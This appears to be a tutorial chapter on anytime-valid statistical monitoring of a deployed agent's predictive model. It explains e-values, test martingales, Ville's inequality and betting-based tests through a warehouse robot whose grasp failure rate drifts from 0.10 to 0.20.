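# Anytime-valid tests of a deployed agent's predictive model

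## Why repeated checks of an agent's forecasts raise false alarms

An anytime-valid test is a statistical test whose limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. Statisticians developed such tests for experiments that people watch as results come in. The tests also suit a robot or software agent that acts on forecasts, because every action yields new evidence about how good the forecasts are.

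An agent with a *predictive model* repeatedly forecasts the outcome of an action, acts, and observes what happens. The model assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the past and the action taken. A monitor, usually a separate program, compares the forecasts with the outcomes and raises an alarm when they disagree too much. The agent could then hand control to a human. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, design monitors for agents whose safety proofs assume a model of the environment. The proofs hold only for the model, so an alarm warns a supervisory safety layer or a human overseer that the proofs may no longer apply to the real environment.

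The running example in this section is a warehouse robot that picks items out of bins. Its predictive model gives each grasp a 0.10 probability of failing. At first this is correct, and grasps fail independently at that rate. Then the true rate rises to 0.20, perhaps because a supplier switches to slicker packaging, but the model still forecasts 0.10. Detecting the change requires counting failures over many grasps, because one grasp in ten failed on average even before it.

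After the change, the robot's model is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the process that generates the data. A class of models can also be misspecified. The class that allows any constant failure rate contains both 0.10 and 0.20, but it is misspecified if the rate climbs through the day as the gripper wears. *Drift* is an abrupt or gradual change in the process that generates the data. Drift and misspecification often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the engineers had measured the failure rate badly, the model would have been wrong from the first grasp without any drift. A model that already allows for gripper wear can remain correct while the failure rate climbs.

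### What a single test guarantees

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the data may count against. Here, the null hypothesis is that every grasp fails with probability 0.10. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the model has a 3% chance of being right. A common rule rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. This limits the probability of a *false alarm*, the rejection of a true null hypothesis, to 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistical practice, explains that an ordinary p-value requires the rule for when to stop collecting data to be set beforehand, which users easily forget.

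Suppose the engineers decide in advance to check the model once, after 100 grasps. If the model is right, they should expect about 10 failures. The chance of 15 or more is 7.3% and the chance of 16 or more is 4.0%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the model at 16 or more failures. If the true failure rate is 0.20, the test rejects the model with probability 87%, so it works reasonably well for a single check.

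### What happens when the checks continue

The packaging could change next week, so the engineers repeat the test on each new batch of 100 grasps. Suppose the model stays correct and each check has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarm in 20 independent checks is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one. (For the robot's test the figure is 56%, because counts are whole numbers and the cut-off at 16 gives only a 4.0% chance of a false alarm per check.) With daily checks at 5% each, the chance of a year without a false alarm is about seven in a billion. The 5% limit applies to a single check, but the operator cares about false alarms over the whole year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this daily check as the standard trap for people who monitor deployed models.

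One fix is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the checks. With 20 checks planned, each gets 0.25%, which raises the robot's cut-off from 16 failures to 20 and keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 checks below 5%. But the chance that a batch with a true failure rate of 0.20 sets off the alarm falls from 87% to 54%. As a result, if the change comes at the start of a batch, the average *detection delay*, the time between a change and the alarm, rises from about 115 grasps to about 185.

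Sharing the 5% equally among the checks also requires the engineers to know how many checks there will be. A deployed robot has no last check, and if 5% were split equally among infinitely many checks, each share would be zero. Unequal shares can add up to 5% over an unlimited run, for example if check number k gets 0.05/(k(k+1)). By the hundredth batch, however, the share is about five in a million, so the longer the robot has worked well, the more failures it takes to set off the alarm.

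Testing each batch separately also discards evidence, so it seems more sensible to test all the grasps recorded so far at each check. Successive checks then share data and tend to agree, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts a scenario that the statistician worked out, in which ten unadjusted tests of accumulating data raised a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40%. McPherson's remedy for ten tests was a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each one, but he insisted that the trial's protocol fix their number and timing.

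The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly as checks accumulate, but it still approaches 1. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered normally distributed observations with variance 1 and, under the null hypothesis, mean 0. The usual test rejects when the sum of n observations exceeds a√n, for a constant a that sets the error rate. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the sum exceeds a√n for infinitely many n, however large a is. Anyone who tests after every observation will therefore eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

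If the robot's forecasts are correct, the excess of failures over the forecast number after n grasps has a standard deviation of 0.3√n, and a 5% test rejects when the excess passes about 1.64 standard deviations. By 10,000 grasps, the first hundred make up only 1% of the data, so the excess, measured in standard deviations, has a correlation of just 0.1 with its value at 100 grasps. The check at 10,000 grasps therefore has a nearly independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The same is true at a million grasps and at a hundred million. Because the checks can continue indefinitely and the chance of a false alarm at each one does not shrink, a false alarm eventually occurs.

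The theorem puts the largest swings of the record at about √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations, which eventually passes every fixed threshold but grows very slowly. Taken at face value, the formula passes the 5% threshold after some 50 observations. It does not reach 3.09, the threshold that Robbins used as an example of a one-in-a-thousand test, until n is around 10⁵¹, which is more observations than any robot will make. In practice, the harm comes from the first hundreds or thousands of looks, where the error rate is already several times the nominal one. A stricter threshold only delays the false alarms, by an amount that nobody has calculated. Robbins suggested calculating it by setting a minimum and a maximum sample size and bounding the chance of a crossing between them. That works for an experiment with a budget, but a monitor on a deployed agent has no natural maximum.

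Robbins imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who stops sampling as soon as the result looks significant, and added that the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this practice to Feller's 1940 work on studies of extrasensory perception. It also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitor does the same thing by design, because it checks continuously and raises an alarm the first time its statistic crosses the threshold. Its false alarm rate therefore depends on the highest value the statistic ever reaches, not on its value at a time chosen in advance.

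Software for detecting drift can have the same problem. ADWIN, a widely used detector, adapts the length of the window of recent data it examines and bounds the false-alarm probability within a window. Farran points out that this bound does not extend to the whole stream, because the number of implicit tests grows with the stream. Ordinary fixed-sample p-values are not valid under continuous monitoring, but statisticians have constructed sequentially adjusted and "always-valid" p-values for this purpose, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling continuous monitoring incompatible with the definition of a p-value.

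### Where the remedies came from

The French mathematician Jean Ville developed the central idea in the 1930s while studying what makes a sequence of coin flips random. Richard von Mises had proposed that no rule for picking out some of the flips, using only the results of earlier ones, should change the long-run frequency of heads. Ville proved that this requirement was too weak. For any countable list of such rules, a sequence can satisfy the requirement while its frequency of heads approaches one half from one side only, which probability theory rules out for random flips. *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, which Ville wrote in 1955 and which was translated into English in 2009, describes his replacement. A gambler starts with one unit of money and adjusts the bets before each flip based on the earlier results. If the flips are random, no such strategy should make the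 gambler indefinitely rich. Ville called the strategy a martingale and defended his thesis in 1939. A result now known as Ville's inequality uses the gambler's fortune to limit false alarms.

Sequential testing grew out of wartime inspection and weapons work. Abraham Wald developed its theory in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, first in a restricted report of 1943 and then in a paper of 1945, according to Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*. After each observation, Wald's test multiplies a running product by the ratio of the observation's probability under a specified alternative to its probability under the null hypothesis. The test stops as soon as the product leaves an interval (A, B), and rejects the null hypothesis if the product has reached B. The probability of a false rejection is at most 1/B. Wald wanted to reduce the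 average number of observations needed by letting the test stop early.

Wald's test stops once it accepts or rejects the model, but a monitor has to keep checking a model it has accepted, because the packaging may change the next day. In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge addressed this problem for factory inspection with a procedure called CUSUM. Its running total never falls below zero, so the procedure never accepts the output and stops. Page judged such schemes by their *average run length* (ARL), the expected number of items inspected before someone takes action. The ARL should be long when the output is good, because any action is then a false alarm, and short when the output is bad, because the factory keeps producing scrap until the alarm.

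A. P. Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) introduced the "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach, which assesses a forecaster by comparing each forecast, made before the outcome, with the outcome. No observation contributes to its own forecast, which guards against overly favorable results, as Dawid explains in the tutorial *Prequential Analysis*. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states the principle that a criterion for judging forecasts should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that occurred.

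Ordinary p-values generally break this principle because a p-value is a probability over everything that might have happened. If the robot adjusts its forecast to the item and chooses its next item based on the last failure, calculating the p-value would generally require the forecasts that the robot would have issued for sequences of grasps it never made. Those may be impossible to obtain from a learned model that runs only on the situations it encounters. Dawid and Vovk show that for suitable statistics the dependence on these unissued forecasts shrinks as data accumulate, but a monitor must also be reliable early on. A test that needs only the log of forecasts and outcomes therefore suits an agent much better.

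Robbins, Darling, Siegmund and Lai later introduced sequential methods that stay valid whenever the data are checked. According to Ramdas and colleagues, few researchers in sequential analysis pursued these ideas until around 2017, when interest began to grow rapidly. The newer literature centres on the *e-value*, which Ramdas and Wang define in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. Its sequential versions are based directly on Ville's model of a gambler.

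### Two questions for any monitor

Kurečka and colleagues require that a monitor of a sound model have at most a chosen probability α, such as 0.05, of ever raising an alarm, however long it runs. Page's average run length criterion is weaker, since it allows false alarms as long as they are far apart on average. Both requirements depend on what counts as a sound model. A failure rate learned from finite data is almost certainly not exactly right, so a monitor that tests for a rate of exactly 0.10 will eventually raise an alarm over a harmless difference, such as a true rate of 0.103. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test whether the true probabilities lie within a range that the model allows.

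How quickly a monitor raises an alarm when the model is wrong also matters, because a monitor that never raises one avoids false alarms but is useless. If the robot's failure rate is 0.20, every 100 grasps before the alarm produce on average ten more failures than the robot forecast.

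## E-values and test martingales

A monitor can test the robot's forecasts after every grasp by placing bets with imaginary money. At the model's failure probability of 0.10, a ticket that pays 10 units if the grasp fails has a fair price of 1 unit. If the forecasts are correct, no betting strategy can expect to profit at such prices, so a bettor who makes a large profit has found evidence against the forecasts. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, calls this testing by betting and measures the evidence by the factor by which the bettor has multiplied the money at risk. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

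### Fair bets and the bettor's wealth

Suppose the bettor suspects that the failure rate is 0.20. A natural bet multiplies the current wealth by 0.20/0.10 = 2 if the next grasp fails and by 0.80/0.90 = 8/9 if it succeeds. If the true rate is 0.10, the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is 0.20, the expected multiplier is 1.11. Ten grasps with two failures might go as follows, starting from a wealth of 1:

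| Grasp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Wealth | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 1.56 |

About six successes cancel the gain from one failure. After ten grasps with two failures, the wealth is 2² × (8/9)⁸ = 1.56, regardless of the order of the failures.

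The multiplier from a single grasp is an *e-value*, because it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. The sequence of wealths is a *test martingale*. Such a sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … starts at 1, never becomes negative, and satisfies

E[Mₜ | everything observed before observation t] = Mₜ₋₁

under the null hypothesis. If the left side can also be smaller than the right, the sequence is a test *supermartingale*, the wealth of a bettor who sometimes accepts unfavorable odds.

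The forecasts can change from one grasp to the next. If the model assigns probability p(x) to each possible outcome x, the bettor names a rival distribution q and multiplies the wealth by q(x)/p(x) for the outcome that occurs. This bet is fair because the expected multiplier under p is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x), which equals the sum of q(x), or 1. Shafer also proves the converse, that every fair bet is a ratio of this kind, even if the bettor had no rival distribution in mind. In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature, and a skeptic can test the forecaster by betting each day on whatever the forecast covers. In the same way, a bettor can test a robot that chooses its next item in response to the last failure.

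The bettor must fix each bet before seeing the outcome, so the bet can depend only on earlier grasps, the current forecast and the action the robot has chosen. This rule is easy to break by accident. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated 10,000 runs of a fair coin, each with up to 500 flips. They stopped a run and rejected fairness as soon as a statistic reached 20. A valid bet on a 0.65 probability of heads led to rejection in 4.2% of runs. Another statistic used the heads probability that best fitted all the flips so far, including the flip being scored, and led to rejection in 22.5%.

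A null hypothesis may allow several distributions. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 0.10, the same bet still works, because its expected multiplier at a failure rate p is 8/9 + (10/9)p, which is at most 1 for every p up to 0.10. Other null hypotheses require an *e-process*, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. A *stopping time* is a stopping rule that uses only the observations made so far.

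For example, suppose the null hypothesis says that the failure rate is either 0.10 or 0.30, depending on which of two types of packaging the supplier sent. The bettor can play two games on the same grasps, one with fair odds for each rate, and report the smaller of the two wealths. Whichever rate is true, one of the games is fair, and the reported figure never exceeds the wealth in that game. Ramdas and colleagues describe e-processes in general as the minimum wealth over many simultaneous games. They note that for some very broad null hypotheses, such as exchangeability (the claim that the order of the observations does not affect their joint distribution), betting step by step in a single game cannot make money, but useful e-processes still exist. Polson and colleagues use the term "e-process" more narrowly, for test supermartingales only.

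### Ville's inequality

Under the null hypothesis, a test martingale ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. To prove this, fix a number of grasps n. Let the bettor stop betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after grasp n if it has not. The decision to stop uses only past results, so every round remains fair and the expected final wealth is 1. The final wealth is at least 1/α if the bettor got that far and at least 0 otherwise. Therefore

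1 = E[final wealth] ≥ (1/α) × P(the wealth reaches 1/α within n grasps),

and the probability on the right is at most α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited run. For a supermartingale or an e-process, the expected final wealth is at most 1, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, even if an engineer checks the wealth after every grasp. Checking only once a month may miss some crossings, but it can't add false alarms. The engineer can also stop or extend the test for any reason.

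With the bet on 0.20, the alarm goes off if the fifth failure comes by grasp 8, the sixth by grasp 15 or the seventh by grasp 22, and each further failure allows about seven more grasps. Because a failure doubles the wealth, the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. This makes the inequality slightly loose, so the true chance that a sound model ever triggers the alarm is about 4%, not 5%.

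### How fast the wealth grows

The limit on false alarms holds for any sequence of fair bets, including one that never wins anything. The choice of bets determines how soon a wrong model triggers the alarm.

Wealth multiplies, so its logarithm adds. After n grasps the log wealth is a sum of n terms, each equal to ln 2 or ln(8/9). By the law of large numbers, its average per grasp approaches the expected value of one term, which is the *growth rate*. If the true failure rate is 0.20, the growth rate is

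0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444,

so ten typical grasps multiply the wealth by 1.56, as in the table. If the true rate is 0.10, the growth rate is −0.0367, and ten typical grasps reduce the wealth by 31%. The *expected* wealth nevertheless stays at 1, because a few lucky runs make up for many losing ones.

More generally, let p be the model's forecast, q the true distribution and r the rival distribution on which the bettor bets. The growth rate is the expected value, under q, of ln(r/p), and it splits into two parts:

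growth rate = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r).

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected value under q of ln(q/p). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best bet is therefore r = q, and the highest possible growth rate is KL(q‖p). For the robot, this is the 0.0444 calculated above.

If the failure rate is 0.20, a bettor who maximized expected wealth instead would stake everything on failure. This bet multiplies the wealth by 10 after a failure and by 0 after a success, so the expected multiplier is 2, compared with 1.11 for the original bet. But the first successful grasp leaves the bettor with nothing, and no later evidence can raise a wealth of zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The case for the logarithm goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, which Shafer applies to testing. The logarithms of the multipliers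 add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

The growth rate also gives the waiting time. To trigger an alarm, the log wealth must climb from 0 to ln(1/α), and with the best bet it climbs by KL(q‖p) per grasp on average. To a first approximation, the expected wait is

ln(1/α) / KL(q‖p).

For the robot, this is 3.00/0.0444, or about 67 grasps, if the failure rate is 0.20 from the start. Overshooting the threshold raises the average to about 73. Polson and colleagues checked the formula on a coin with a 0.65 probability of heads, testing the null hypothesis of 0.5. The formula gives 65.6 flips to reach 20, and the average over 200,000 simulated runs was 68.2. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 53 flips. For the robot, it is about 60 grasps.

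By the formula, a much stricter threshold lengthens the wait only moderately. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the robot's wait from 67 grasps to 104, and α = 0.001 lengthens it to 156. The batch test that split its 5% among 20 checks took about 185 grasps on average to detect the same failure rate, and its guarantee ended with the twentieth check. The bettor takes longer to detect a change that comes late, because it must first win back what it lost while the model was sound. Change-detection methods such as CUSUM address this problem.

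### Betting without knowing the true rate

Nobody knows the new failure rate in advance. The next table gives first-order waiting times to reach a wealth of 20 for a bettor who guesses the rate correctly and for one who always bets on 0.20.

| True failure rate | Grasps needed, betting on the true rate | Grasps needed, betting on 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,425 | wealth shrinks |
| 0.15 | 245 | 777 |
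| 0.20 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.30 | 19 | 24 |

Overestimating the change weakens the test much more than underestimating it. The bet on a failure rate of 0.20 gains in the long run only if the true rate is above 14.5%. If 12% of grasps fail, the robot fails 20% more often than forecast, but a test using this bet will probably never raise an alarm.

Polson and colleagues simulated a more extreme mismatch. The null hypothesis gave a coin a 0.50 probability of heads, the true probability was 0.55, and the bettor bet on 0.80. Heads multiplied the wealth by 1.6 and tails by 0.4, for a growth rate of −0.154 per flip. The wealth never reached the rejection threshold of 20 in 500 runs of 300 flips, although the null hypothesis was false. The evidence favored the null hypothesis over the bet because 0.80 is further from the true probability than 0.50 is. The short runs also contributed to the failure. Even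 a bet on exactly 0.55 grows by only 0.005 per flip and needs about 600 flips to reach 20, so it would also have missed the threshold in most of the runs. With more flips, that bet would eventually reach the threshold, whereas the bet on 0.80 would continue to lose wealth.

One remedy is to bet on the smallest change that matters. Ramdas and colleagues report that when the alternative includes every rate above some minimum, as well as the minimum itself, betting on the minimum gives the best worst-case growth rate. Engineers who care about failure rates of 0.15 and above would bet on 0.15. If the true rate were 0.20, they would need about 85 grasps, compared with 67 for a bet on 0.20. If it were 0.30, they would need about 37, compared with 19 for a bet on 0.30.

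Betting only part of the wealth has the same effect. A bettor who sets aside half the wealth before each grasp and bets the rest on 0.20 multiplies the total by 1.5 after a failure and by 17/18 after a success, exactly as a full bet on 0.15 would. The break-even failure rate falls from 14.5% to 12.4%.

Betting too little also reduces power, the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials of up to 200 pairs of patients, with response rates of 45% for the treatment and 30% for the control. For each pair, the bettor staked a fixed fraction of the wealth on the treated patient doing better. The test detected the effect in 72% of trials with the best fraction, 0.31, and in 59% with a fraction of 0.50. With a fraction of 0.10, it detected the effect in only 12%, because the wealth grew too slowly to reach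 the threshold in time. The false alarm rate stayed below its 2.5% limit for every fraction, so a poor choice of bet affected only the power.

The bettor can avoid picking a single rate by using a *mixture*, which splits the initial money equally among three strategies that bet on 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, and adds up their wealths. The total is at least a third of what the best of the three would have had if it had started with all the money. If the true rate is 0.20, the mixture needs at most ln 3/0.0444, or about 25, more grasps than a bettor who knew the rate. Polson and colleagues recommend mixtures as protection against bad guesses like the one in their simulation.

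The bettor can also learn the failure rate from the data, for example by estimating it before each grasp as (failures so far + 1)/(grasps so far + 2) and betting on that estimate. Without the added 1 and 2, the estimate would be zero until the first failure, so the bettor would stake everything on success and lose it all when a grasp failed. Betting on the smoothed estimate produces exactly the same wealth as a mixture that spreads the money evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

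Learning is expensive at first, because the estimate begins at one half. After 100 grasps with 20 failures, the learning bettor has a wealth of 8.5, while a bettor who had bet on 0.20 throughout has 85. At a growth rate of 0.0444, that factor of ten is worth about 52 grasps. (A robot whose own model keeps learning also changes the odds that it offers, which raises separate questions.)

### Averaging and multiplying

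A mixture of e-values is a weighted average of them, and it is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. Engineers can therefore average the wealths of several monitors applied to the same grasps, provided they choose the weights without looking at the data.

Picking the best monitor after seeing the results is not safe. Polson and colleagues describe two bettors on a fair coin who each start with a wealth of 1. One stakes everything on heads and the other stakes everything on tails. After one flip, the richer bettor always has a wealth of 2, while their average wealth is always 1.

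Averaging also explains a familiar correction for repeated attempts. Shafer considers a scientist who tests 20 possible influences at the 5% level and finds one significant result. As a bet, each test costs 1 unit and pays 20 if it succeeds. The scientist staked 20 units and got 20 back, which is no evidence of anything. This verdict could be unfair if the first 19 experiments were promising but not significant, because all-or-nothing bets discard partial evidence. Graded bets keep it, and the product of many results slightly above 1 can be large.

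E-values can be multiplied if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. This is why the bettor can carry all the wealth from one grasp to the next, and why the engineers can change the betting strategy between shifts. If two robots grasp independently and their monitors stand at 5 and 6, the combined evidence is 30, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. If both monitors watch the same robot, the average, 5.5, is valid but the product is not. For example, if both monitors bet on 0.20 and the true rate is 0.10, the product of their multipliers on a single grasp has an expected value of 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 64/81 = 1.11, so its expected value would grow with each grasp even though the model is right.

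### P-values and Bayes factors

Small p-values and large e-values both count against the null hypothesis. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, and dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives a p-value that stays valid under continuous monitoring. But the reciprocal of a p-value is not always a valid e-value. Suppose 16 of the robot's first 100 grasps fail. The ordinary p-value is 0.04, which has a reciprocal of 25, but the bettor who backed a failure rate of 0.20 has a wealth of only 3.3. Shafer explains that a bettor could have earned the reciprocal of the p-value only by knowing the result in advance and choosing the rejection threshold to match.

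The current wealth can also fall as more data arrive, so engineers should use it to judge how strong the evidence is now. The alarm depends on whether the highest wealth so far, which cannot fall, has reached 20.

A *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the data, where each hypothesis may average over several distributions using prior weights. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution and the weights were fixed beforehand, the Bayes factor is an e-value. Otherwise it often is not. Suppose the null hypothesis gives equal weight to failure rates of 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.10. The Bayes factor for a rate of 0.20 against this null is then 2 if the first grasp fails and 8/9 if it succeeds. If the true rate is 0.15, the expected value is 1.06, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value, even though the average over the two null rates is exactly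 1.

A Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds to give the posterior odds. Raising an alarm only when wealth reaches 20 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, but a wealth of 20 does not mean that the model is wrong with probability 95%. If the engineers initially gave a rise to 0.20 a probability of 0.1%, with 0.10 as the only other possibility, a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of the rise increases that probability to about 2%.

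### What anytime validity costs

Critics object that anytime-valid tests have low power. At grasp 100, the bet on 0.20 needs 19 failures to raise an alarm, while a single test planned for that grasp needs 16. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated a test for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. The fixed-sample test detected the shift with probability 0.90, and a representative e-process detected it with probability 0.44. They say that matching the power of a fixed-sample test often requires nearly twice as many observations.

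*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares the power of three tests on 100 normal observations with a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. The standard test rejects a mean of zero with probability 91%. A sequential likelihood-ratio test that uses the true mean rejects with probability 79%, and one that has to learn the mean from the data rejects with probability 47%. In this example, sequential testing itself lowers power by 12 percentage points, and not knowing which mean to bet on lowers it by another 32.

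Defenders reply that power at one fixed moment is the wrong comparison. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) finds a loss of power at any given time in its simulations, but points out that a single anytime-valid test achieves its power at every time, while a fixed-sample test does so only at the time chosen in advance. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed-sample test needs 2,676 observations for 95% power. The sequential test has 73% power if analysts check it only at that sample size. If they can stop earlier or continue longer, it needs fewer observations on average and misses fewer effects.

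Sokolova and Sokolov compared e-values with group sequential tests, which plan a limited number of looks and set stricter thresholds for them. With five looks, the group sequential test had 87% power and the e-value 69%. With a look after each of the 200 pairs, the e-value's power rose to 75% and the group sequential test's fell to 10%. This reversal deserves little weight because the drop probably comes from unstable estimates in the first few pairs. For a normally distributed statistic, a standard calculation gives the same type of threshold about 86% power under continuous looks. The recalibrated test also had a false alarm rate of 4.3%, above its 2.5% limit.

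Koning and van Meer show that fixing a final sample size N eliminates the power loss. Their method tracks the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the ordinary test will reject at N given the data so far. For the robot, this probability would start at 4.0%, the chance of at least 16 failures in 100 grasps, and change after every grasp until it reached 0 or 1. Dividing it by its starting value gives a test martingale, so anyone can inspect it at any time, and at N it gives the same result as the ordinary test. Holmes and Walker stop as soon as a similar probability passes a threshold. Their version had a power of 0.91 in the simulation above, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed one.

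Both methods need an N, which a robot in open-ended service does not have. In betting terms, an ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet on the whole sample, which pays 1/α if the test rejects and nothing otherwise. It gets its extra power at N by losing all its money whenever it does not reject. Koning and van Meer note that a test that ends at zero leaves nothing to continue with. If the packaging changes at grasp 101, a monitor built around 100 grasps has no money left to bet, while the bettor on 0.20 still has some. However, engineers running a pilot of exactly 100 grasps would do better with the test that ends at 100.

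## Three hypotheses a monitor can test

A betting test limits false alarms only for the null hypothesis it tests, so the engineers have to decide what an alarm should mean. It could mean that the robot's forecasts are wrong, that something has changed, or that the robot fails too often, and each of these can be true without the other two.

Three situations show the difference. Suppose the robot picks equal numbers of boxes and bags, and its grasps fail on 5% of boxes and 15% of bags, so 10% of all grasps fail.

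- **Wrong but stable.** The model has forecast a failure rate of 0.10 since the first day, but the true rate has been 0.20 all along.
- **A harmless change in the inputs.** The warehouse starts to stock more boxes, which now make up 80% of the grasps. The model still forecasts correctly for both kinds of item, and the overall failure rate falls to 7%.
- **Slightly wrong.** The true rate is 0.103 instead of 0.10, a difference too small to affect any decision.

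### The forecasts are correct

The bet on a failure rate of 0.20 already tests this hypothesis for grasps that either fail or succeed. The robot might also forecast how many seconds each grasp will take, with a different distribution for each item. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) puts all such forecasts on one scale. It replaces each outcome Y with

U = F(Y),

the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome or a smaller one. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of finishing within two seconds and the grasp takes exactly two seconds, U is 0.30.

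If the forecast is correct and continuous, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the example, U is at most 0.30 exactly when the grasp takes at most two seconds, which has a probability of 0.30, and the same reasoning applies to every other value. The PIT values are also independent, even if the grasps are dependent and the forecasts keep changing. A correct forecast is correct given everything known before the outcome, so U is uniform whatever the earlier values were. The caution in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that independence is only approximate for sequential data applies to forecasts that are right on average but ignore some of the past.

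Outcomes that can take only a few values need a *randomised* form of the transform. Count a success as 0 and a failure as 1. With a forecast of 0.10, F(0) is 0.90 and F(1) is 1, so U could take only two values. The monitor therefore draws U at random between 0 and 0.90 after a success, and between 0.90 and 1 after a failure. In general,

U = F(Y−) + V × p(Y),

where F(Y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome smaller than Y, p(Y) is the forecast probability of Y itself, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is correct, the top tenth of the scale receives a tenth of the values, and U is uniform again.

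To test for uniformity, the bettor chooses a *betting function* g, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and multiplies the wealth by g(U). The expected multiplier is 1 if U is uniform. Setting g to 8/9 below 0.90 and to 2 above it reproduces the bet on a failure rate of 0.20. Other betting functions detect other faults, such as overconfidence. An outcome lies in the forecast's central 95% interval exactly when U is between 0.025 and 0.975, so an overconfident model produces too many values of U near 0 and 1. *Recipes* folds the scale of U at 0.5 so that a test can reject overconfident forecasts while accepting overcautious ones.

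The monitor raises an alarm if outcomes keep departing from the forecasts in a way that increases wealth under its betting function, but it can miss a model that ignores useful information. Suppose a cruder model forecasts 0.10 for every grasp, while boxes and bags arrive in random order. One grasp in ten fails, with no pattern over time, so the PIT values are independent and uniform, and no test that uses only those values can detect the fault. A bettor who sees each item before the grasp can detect it. Betting on 0.05 for boxes and 0.15 for bags takes about 207 grasps to reach a wealth of 20.

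*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) studies bets of this kind. The engineers write down a corrected forecast in advance, for example that the odds of failure have doubled for bags, and use it as the rival distribution. The null hypothesis covers only the outcome given the input, so the test stays valid however the inputs are chosen. An alarm means the correction predicts better than the original model, but Choi stresses that it does not identify the cause. For example, a correction meant for slicker bags could also predict better because the gripper is worn.

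This kind of test works well in the wrong-but-stable case, where the bet on 0.20 raises an alarm after about 67 grasps. The change to more boxes keeps the chance of a false alarm within the permitted 5%, because the forecast for each item is still correct. But the slightly wrong model eventually fails the test. If the forecast is 0.10 and the true rate is 0.103, the best possible bet needs about 60,000 grasps to raise an alarm, or two months at 1,000 grasps a day. *Recipes* illustrates the same problem for fixed samples with a coverage curve that lies inside the acceptance limits for 50 observations but outside those for 500.

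The remedy is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. If the engineers can accept any failure rate up to 0.12, the bettor bets on 0.20 at odds that are fair for 0.12. A failure multiplies the wealth by 0.20/0.12 = 1.67, and a success multiplies it by 0.80/0.88 = 0.91. The null hypothesis then covers every rate up to 0.12, including 0.103. Choi constructs tests of this kind for a broad family of distributions. With the tolerance, detecting a true rate of 0.20 takes about 116 grasps instead of about 67.

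### Nothing has changed

A monitor can also test for change without comparing the observations to the forecast probabilities. The null hypothesis is then that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent observations from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is.

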